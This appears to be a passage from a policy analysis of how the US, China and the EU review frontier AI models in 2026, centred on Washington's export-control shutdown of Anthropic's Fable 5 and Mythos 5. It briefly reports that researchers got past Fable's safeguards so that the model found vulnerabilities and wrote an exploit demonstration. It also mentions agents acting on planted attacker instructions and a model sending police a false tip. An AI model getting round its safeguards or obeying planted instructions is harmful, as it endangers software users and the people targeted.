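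Incident reports would help anyone who reviews models before release, because they show what the tests missed. But they often arrive late. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and nobody noticed for 72 days that an Anthropic model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A duty to report immediately might shorten delays like OpenAI's, but a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The article, written by a co-founder of a security firm, also objects that the government's definition of an incident excludes actions an agent takes because an attacker planted instructions for it. A developer could follow the voluntary practices fully and still leave these actions out of its reports.

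### How a voluntary scheme can still bind

Heron's maker can legally refuse the NSA's review, but it may be afraid to, even if no official threatens it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month's delay costs the company $300 million and that retaliation by an angry administration would cost it $6 billion in lost contracts and sales. The company does better by taking part if it thinks a refusal carries more than a 5% chance of retaliation.

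Government contracts are an obvious source of this fear. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that in June Trump directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster to meet "surging demand". Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) argues that the large technology companies still need Trump's goodwill to win such contracts. No public rule makes the review a condition of a contract, but an official choosing between two suppliers could easily prefer the one that had cooperated. A company that lost a contract this way would struggle to prove why, whereas a statutory fine has a stated maximum and the company can contest it in court.

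The choice of partners also gives officials leverage over developers. Heron's maker would like its first users to be firms that will become large customers, while officials might prefer hospitals or defence suppliers. Early access benefits the partners too, because they can start fixing their systems before their competitors do. Even before the order, the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos access to 70 more organisations, beyond the 50 that already had it. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House cited national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. A safety test could not have settled the second concern, which was about the government's own access to the model.

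Companies may also cooperate to avoid stricter regulation or prosecution. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, and bills in Congress would make review compulsory. The order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors would probably struggle to show that a developer intended its agents to break in during a test, but Clayton has said of such hacking, "If your product does that, you are responsible." However, Engadget expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to investigate how closely the companies have worked with Trump, which may make them more careful about private arrangements with the White House.

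Section 3(c) does not protect a developer from any of these pressures, because it limits only what officials can do under that section. The administration has binding powers under other laws, including the export controls it used on Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. A developer deciding whether to volunteer Heron for review has to consider those powers as well as the order.

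## Three White House interventions in 2026

In April, the Trump administration dropped a former Anthropic researcher as head of CAISI. Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, it used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. In September, it asked developers to withhold new models from British testers. Much of the evidence on all three episodes comes from unnamed officials, whose accounts conflict with Anthropic's and sometimes with one another.

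Anthropic was already on bad terms with the Pentagon. It had refused to let the military use its models without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Other parts of the government still wanted its products. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) notes reports that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared with only about 40 organisations. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reports that by early May the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get round the Pentagon's designation. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic therefore cannot explain everything the administration did to the company that year.

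### Collin Burns's four days at CAISI

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. It soon replaced him with Chris Fall, who had headed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. On the record, the department praised Fall's scientific leadership. One of its officials thanked Burns and told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

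The usual explanation for the change comes from unnamed sources. The Hill reported that the White House pushed Burns out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* gives the same account but may be repeating the same reporting. Mitchell's sources said that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when Commerce chose Fall. The accounts differ on whether Burns had started and whether the White House or Commerce made the decision.

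The sequence looks more like a late objection from somebody senior than a concern about conflicts of interest, although Commerce may simply have come to prefer an experienced administrator. Burns would have overseen tests of models from his last employer, Anthropic, and its main rival, and a strict ethics official might reasonably have objected. But Commerce knew his employment history when it chose him. It could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic, or cited a conflict of interest as its reason.

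None of the reports connects Burns's removal to a test result. Its effect on later tests would be indirect. Many people who can test frontier models learned how at a frontier developer, so a ban on ties to one disfavoured company would make it harder for CAISI to hire. The remaining staff might also worry that a favourable finding about Anthropic would look like loyalty to the company. In the threshold model, that is a negative political payoff for approving one company's products, and it can arise without anyone giving an order.

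The Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman became acting head while remaining director of NIST. The White House's announcement of Gold Eagle, a clearing house for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, did not name CAISI among the agencies developing it, according to PYMNTS. A government can weaken a testing office by leaving it without a permanent head and giving new work to others, even if it never interferes with the office's findings.

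### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who would use it to defend computer systems.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that by then the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak. A British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had both models before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

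Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The next day, Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that export controls were coming. Lutnick made the call at Trump's direction, according to an unnamed US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

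Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, access to either model without a licence, wherever they lived. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic says the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

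The same US official said that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the administration was using an export rule to recall a product from Americans as well as foreigners. Another official's remarks, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, support this reading. This official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems.

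Anthropic disputes part of this, saying the government explicitly approved Fable's deployment. Officials told Axios that the company had failed to "honor" the executive order. Both sides may be describing real conversations with different agencies. It is unclear what honouring the order would have involved, because it was only a week old when Anthropic released Fable and the agencies had until August to write the procedure.

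On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations, but kept Fable 5 offline. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

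### What Anthropic changed

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's technique led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and passes the request to an older, weaker model. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

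A 99% success rate gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If the classifier stopped exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within 69 tries. Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* makes the broader objection that the classifier recognises a type of request but the model keeps the underlying ability, and that a filter built for one known technique gives no protection against the next one.

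This is a small change to have ended a worldwide shutdown. The recall was out of proportion if Amazon's technique was a minor problem, and if the technique showed serious weakness in the safeguards, most of that weakness was probably still there on 1 July. The timing makes more sense if the government wanted two or three weeks to patch its own systems, as the official quoted by Transformer suggested. The administration has not said publicly whether it did so.

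Anthropic also promised much more than the classifier. Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's own list includes earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, and significant computing power for government testing. CAISI would benefit from the computing power, but an office that tests models on a developer's donated computers depends on that developer's goodwill. There was also no statute limiting what Lutnick could ask for while Anthropic's best products were offline.

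### The part that CAISI and the NSA played

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. In the reported exchange, he did not say what CAISI had found or when. He also said that letters of this kind need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

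Only about a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter. CAISI's testers could have repeated Amazon's technique in that time, especially if they already had access to Fable, but they would hardly have had time for a thorough comparison with other models. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. An unnamed official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the problem clearly needed attention, so the tests may have come before or after the letter.

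There is better evidence that both agencies helped decide when the models could return. The official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate and that various agency heads then approved the later ones. Anthropic confirms that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. It also says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic's wording implies that this description covers the old safeguards. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the protections whose weakness had supposedly justified the recall. But Anthropic has an interest in describing the findings this way, and CAISI could not easily correct its account because it had reportedly been told not to publish. According to Gizmodo, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office also took part in the technical talks on Fable, was one of the officials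 behind that instruction.

### How the administration treated OpenAI

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, Cairncross's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) relied on one unnamed source for the details, but OpenAI soon confirmed it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request.

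| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Licence requirement, backed by penalties | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Stated concern | A way past Fable's safeguards | Hacking ability similar to that of Mythos |
| Who had access | Nobody outside Anthropic for two weeks, then approved organisations | A small group of partners from the start |

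The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners received the models through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI objected publicly, as Anthropic had, and said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

Axios's source said that the government was responding to what GPT-5.6 could do and had not suddenly become stricter. The source also said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Fable went offline. That could explain much of the difference in how the government treated the two companies, because officials did not need a legal order if OpenAI agreed to a request, and a launch is easier to limit in advance than to reverse. But the request became public 13 days after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, and by then OpenAI knew that refusing might lead to a legal order.

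The administration has described its own role inconsistently. One official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases and that companies participate voluntarily, according to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. But when Lutnick announced Fable's return, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it (quoted in Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Axios also reports that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

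### Security concern or retaliation

Several facts support the security explanation. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable had the same abilities, with safeguards restricting them. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic's products became unavailable. According to the White House, officials had also threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios, however, that the company had cut off the customer, a global telecoms firm, without needing a threat.

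The administration's other behaviour also suggests that it was not punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had been repairing relations with the company that spring, and a White House official told Axios that the dispute had nothing to do with the shutdown. The controls ended in less than three weeks, and OpenAI also faced restrictions on a comparable model.

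The strongest evidence for unequal treatment is that the government left weaker models alone. Anthropic tested several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says they could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable finding, and that every one could produce the report's one exploit demonstration. Anthropic is an interested party, but independent security experts made much the same point in an open letter to the administration. Officials could fairly answer that a gap in Fable's safeguards matters more, because the next gap might expose abilities that GPT-5.5 does not have. That is a good argument for testing Fable urgently, but a weaker one for switching off a model that Anthropic says has hundreds of millions of users before the testing is done.

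Administration sources talked a great deal about Anthropic's attitude. "They screwed us," one official told Axios. Others complained that the company had dismissed Amazon's report and then enlisted a security expert the administration considered a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a better attitude from Anthropic might be enough, since perfect safeguards may be impossible.

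A real security worry most likely started the episode, and irritation with Anthropic most likely made the response harsher. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon dispute caused the letter, although Transformer is right that the poor relationship makes the motive hard to judge. Annoyance at a company's tone is still political pressure, because it influences a release decision and has nothing to do with test evidence. The government could have addressed much of the suspicion by running Amazon's technique on GPT-5.5 and publishing the comparison.

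### Licensing by letter

Lutnick's document was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security. Using one to restrict an AI model was new, and the legal basis looks weak.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two departures from the department's past practice. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access,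 which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The government's best reply is probably that access can give away some of the technology through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the rules do not treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export of this kind, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program.

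Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may not have to rule on them. The precedent is useful to the government either way. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the executive order.

The Cato Institute calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than an open one. Cato dislikes the FDA's approval process and does not want it copied for AI. But it points out that the FDA must decide on technical grounds linked to specific risks, under powers that Congress defined, and that a formal regime would give companies published reasons and a chance to appeal. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private. Cato also worries that officials will be tempted to punish disfavoured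 companies whose products generate speech.

Cato's own example does not fit its conclusion that companies which refuse voluntary testing will probably face retaliation. Anthropic gave Fable to government testers before the launch, though officials dispute how well it cooperated, and still lost the model three days after the launch. The case suggests that taking part may not protect a company, which is a worse problem for a voluntary scheme. Heron's maker would have less reason to volunteer if a month of NSA testing did not reduce the risk of a letter from the Commerce Department.

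Transformer argues that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after customers had begun to rely on the product. Anthropic also says that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. Mayer Brown suggests a more modest change within existing law, which is for Commerce to publish the technical features that bring a model under export control so that every developer can see the threshold.

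A statute alone would not have been enough. The FDA had one in 2020 when it authorised hydroxychloroquine on thin evidence, after the president had promoted the drug. But the agency had to state its grounds publicly, so outsiders could compare them with the results of the British trial. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no grounds that the company or anyone else could test.

### Britain's lost and restored access

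Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first major model a developer had withheld from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist to please the administration.

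On 24 September, Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. It cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official (Reuters, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The request is therefore fairly well established, although its exact wording and date are not public.

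It was apparently only a request, but *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek article on enikos.gr summarising Politico, says the companies had to choose between turning away British testers and annoying the White House. Anthropic had reason to be careful after June. When it launched Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to extend access beyond a group of American organisations.

UK AISI nonetheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week, and has since published results. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, mentioned the test in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The test is compatible with the White House's request if the White House wanted to see each model first rather than ban British testing altogether. American officials may have finished reviewing Astra early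 enough for UK AISI to test it before release. OpenAI may also have given UK AISI the model before receiving the request. Or Anthropic, which was keeping Mythos 5.1 within the United States anyway, may have read the request more strictly than OpenAI did. The dates of the American reviews would settle the matter, but the government does not publish them.

Ticong notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI was able to test Mythos 5, even though that model had also been limited to selected American organisations. This is probably because UK AISI had Mythos 5 before its launch on 9 June, and Washington restricted it to approved organisations later that month.

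The senior US official told Politico that American review before sharing "has been our policy with every new frontier model" and that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This is a reasonable concern if a new model can find flaws in software that the US government uses, since every extra copy or login adds a chance of a leak. A short delay would do Britain little harm. But when the American review lasts until launch, a rule that America goes first prevents the British from testing the model before release, and any weakness they would have found reaches the first users. The rule also excludes the tester with more capacity, as Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted by TNW, points out.

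Others see the request as a claim to control. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, also quoted by TNW, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in the same week as the Politico report, which gives McBride's argument some support.

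The administration soon changed course. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House (Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). The Telegraph credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). Narayan confirmed the change the next day and partly credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles (NDTV Profit).

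Britain regained its access 17 days after the dispute became public, apparently without any new legal right to it. It has a well-funded institute, an energetic minister and a king who can host the executives, so it may have an easier time than most allies. Kenya and South Korea, which also belong to the international network of institutes, might find it harder to get a similar decision reversed.

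### How far the cases apply to other governments

These cases cannot show how often national gatekeepers give way to pressure, because journalists hear about the disputes, and most of the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by May produced no public quarrel. The cases are also poor evidence on whether pressure usually favours approval or rejection. All three interventions restricted something, but if an official had quietly pushed a dangerous model through, the developer would have had no reason to complain and outsiders might never have known.

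The three interventions are also not really independent observations. Anthropic was at the centre of each, Lutnick's department was involved in the first two, and Cairncross's office took part in the June talks and the British request. Another administration might have respected CAISI's staff and given reasons for its decisions. A government with a less personal style could also apply pressure in ways that produce fewer angry quotes.

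None of the three interventions tested a properly protected national certifier, either. CAISI had no statute, its director had no fixed term, and nobody had published a threshold for release. Supporters of national certification can fairly say that the episodes strengthen their case for creating those protections, but protecting the certifier would not be enough. If an independent agency had passed Fable on 8 June, Lutnick could still have sent his letter on the 12th, because the power he claimed came from export law and did not depend on any safety verdict. Congress would also have to require the rest of the government to respect a certificate, or at least to produce new evidence before overriding it.

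A multilateral certifier would have faced the same problem. UK AISI had tested Fable before its release, but that did not stop Washington from withdrawing the model. A certificate signed by twelve countries would have made the recall more embarrassing, particularly if the signatories had published their tests, but could not have prevented it.

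## Legal requirements in China and the European Union

Developers in China and the European Union can read most of the rules in advance, whereas Anthropic lost Fable 5 because of a private letter that relied on a disputed reading of export law. China requires providers of public AI services to pass an assessment before launch. The EU lets developers release a model without prior approval, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to inspect the model, fine the developer and order the model off the market.

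### Filing before launch in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization" (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). These phrases are vague and cover most public chatbots. A company that uses a model only for its own work, or sells it only abroad, does not have to file.

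China requires two filings, one for the algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration and one for the generative service with the administration's provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. An app that calls a model that has already completed this process needs only to register with the local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Once the product is live, it must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

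Filing in China works much like getting a permit, because a service that needs a filing number cannot lawfully open without one. The provider does much of the measurement itself, but the Cyberspace Administration judges the result, decides whether the service may open and punishes providers that ignore the rules. The Cyberspace Administration is also an office of the Communist Party's central leadership, so it is not institutionally separate from the politicians.

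### What the Chinese standard tests

The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration. *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025, English translation) lists 31 risks in five groups and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

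| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions for each | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | Subverting state power, separatism, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of others' rights | 7 | 20 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health |
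| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | Grossly wrong or useless medical or financial information |

The first group is the most political, although its ban on promoting terrorism could also appear in a European law. Most of the other groups cover ordinary consumer and civil-rights concerns. The standard also sets technical requirements for providers, who must check regularly for backdoors, watch for attempts to hijack the model through its inputs, and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users. They must also repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, which partly addresses the problem of outdated certificates.

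The 90% pass mark is an average across all questions. If a bank has exactly 2,000 questions, with 50 on each of four risks, a model could give unacceptable answers to all 200 of those and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults about someone's home region, but it would be a poor rule for instructions on making a pathogen, where one usable answer can be enough to cause harm.

To test refusals, the standard requires a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a weaker source than the standard itself, the model is tested on 300 questions from each bank and must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and at most 5% of the second. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass, the model therefore has to discuss politics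 acceptably, and a developer cannot simply train it to avoid the subject.

The state has less need to put political pressure on individual verdicts under the Chinese standard, because the test already includes its political preferences. An honest tester who follows the rules will still fail a model for saying the wrong thing about separatism. The system is therefore a poor template for anyone who wants to separate safety from politics, but its explicit thresholds would be useful elsewhere because developers would know what percentage their models had to reach.

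Developers also helped to set those numbers. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and MiniMax are among the drafting organisations, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard requires a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated weekly, which is a greater burden for a start-up than for Baidu. This fits George Stigler's argument that industries shape regulation for their own benefit. But the regulators could hardly have written a workable test without engineers. The translation's introductory note expresses doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and often replace their models.

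### Filings, sanctions and frontier risks

China had 346 filed generative AI services by the end of March 2025, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of the year, with 446 added in 2025. Digital Policy Alert lists 796 filed services in February 2026, plus 481 registered applications. Its entry *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* lists another 72 filings and 49 registrations in March and April, which brings the totals to 868 and 530.

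The 2025 figure averages between eight and nine filings a week. Provincial offices share the work, but this pace suggests something closer to a routine check than to the weeks UK AISI's experts spend attacking a frontier model. The counts also exclude applications that failed or were abandoned, so outsiders cannot estimate how often the system blocks a harmless service.

Enforcement after launch is on a much larger scale. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration announced that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to the July AI monthly from the law firm Merits & Tree. These are mostly problems with applications and the content people make with them, so the campaign shows that the regulator is willing to act but provides little evidence of whether it can judge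 how dangerous a model is.

There is little sign that the filing process has moved towards frontier risks. None of the 31 risks is specifically about hacking ability, biological weapons or loss of control. An official might count some of these as "endangering national security", but the question bank mostly tests a model's answers, whereas Heron's 14% came from letting it work with tools. Heron could therefore pass the question bank even if it were able to take over a practice network.

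Chinese regulators have recently focused on matters other than capability tests. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* describes tougher enforcement in late 2025 and plans for rules on humanlike AI services, AI chips and ready-made AI machines. A 2026 survey of Chinese AI law by the firm Han Kun ends with the rules on humanlike services, which took effect that July. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of human control, but it is guidance, and a filing does not depend on it. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, and Merits & Tree reports that the government's planning agency wants to speed up a general AI law. The general law could add capability tests. Some Chinese developers or state laboratories may already run such tests privately, but the published filing rules do not require them.

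### What a developer must do before a European release

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it.

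Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The news site Arab48 (2026) points out that these duties still apply if the developer publishes the weights. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period, so the Commission has to check a model's release date as well as its maker.

Most large developers try to show compliance through a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Under the code, a developer writes down in advance how it will measure risks and which ones it will accept. It normally sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.

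None of these requirements amounts to prior approval. Heron's maker would notify the Commission, run its tests, decide that 14% was acceptable with the safeguards on, send its report and release the model the same day, whether or not the AI Office had read the report. The developer also proposes its own threshold, whereas the Chinese regulator starts from a published one. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), calls for full enforcement of the Act and the code. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

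Article 55 of the Act does not mention external experts, although Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use them (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The code does require them, unless the developer's model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Meta refused to sign the code, complaining that it went far beyond the Act (ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*). Meta must still comply with the Act but can show compliance in another way.

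### The Commission's powers

The European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). If they fail, it can demand information, evaluate the model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. If Heron's maker had a turnover of €20 billion, it could be fined up to €600 million.

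*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission can ask for the same access as the developer's own employees, including to the source code and the weights. It can make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity so that the developer cannot learn the test questions. METR, by contrast, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

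The Commission can also appoint outside experts. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and what contracts they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one whose independence is in serious doubt. These rules address the commercial conflicts of interest that arose under the Common Criteria, because the developer neither hires nor chooses the tester.

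If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that a developer has broken the Act, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These measures include keeping the model off the market, so the Commission could stop a model before anybody in Europe used it. A dangerous model would be harder to stop this way if its developer had complied with the Act.

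A developer facing an EU fine can see the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to respond. Its outside lawyers and experts can read most of the file, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. Anthropic had none of these protections in June, when Lutnick's letter arrived on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. The Commission could also issue an urgent order quickly, but it would have to base the order on an apparent breach of a published law.

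### The scientific panel and the AI Office's staff

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and national regulators, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission may then use its investigative powers, but does not have to.

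An alert could make it more awkward to yield to political pressure, because a commissioner who ignored a dangerous model would be doing so despite a written expert warning on record. This protection is limited because the Commission selects the panel's members. Reports about the first inquiries describe the panel as giving advice and do not mention a formal alert, so this part of the law seems untested.

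The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission, but only some worked on the safety of advanced models. The others work on areas such as research funding and helping businesses adopt AI. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. His job covers innovation and adoption as well as testing, a double role similar to one the FAA once had. To make up for its small staff, the Office has sought outside contractors, including some to evaluate AI agents (European Commission).

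### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be wrong because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia received requests. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. A larger group of recipients had not published proper summaries of their training data.

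According to Mondaq, the requests to model developers are legally binding, because Article 91 lets the Commission require the documents that show compliance. Each was titled "Simple request for information", a term that for some AI systems means a request the company does not have to answer, although it can be liable for a misleading reply.

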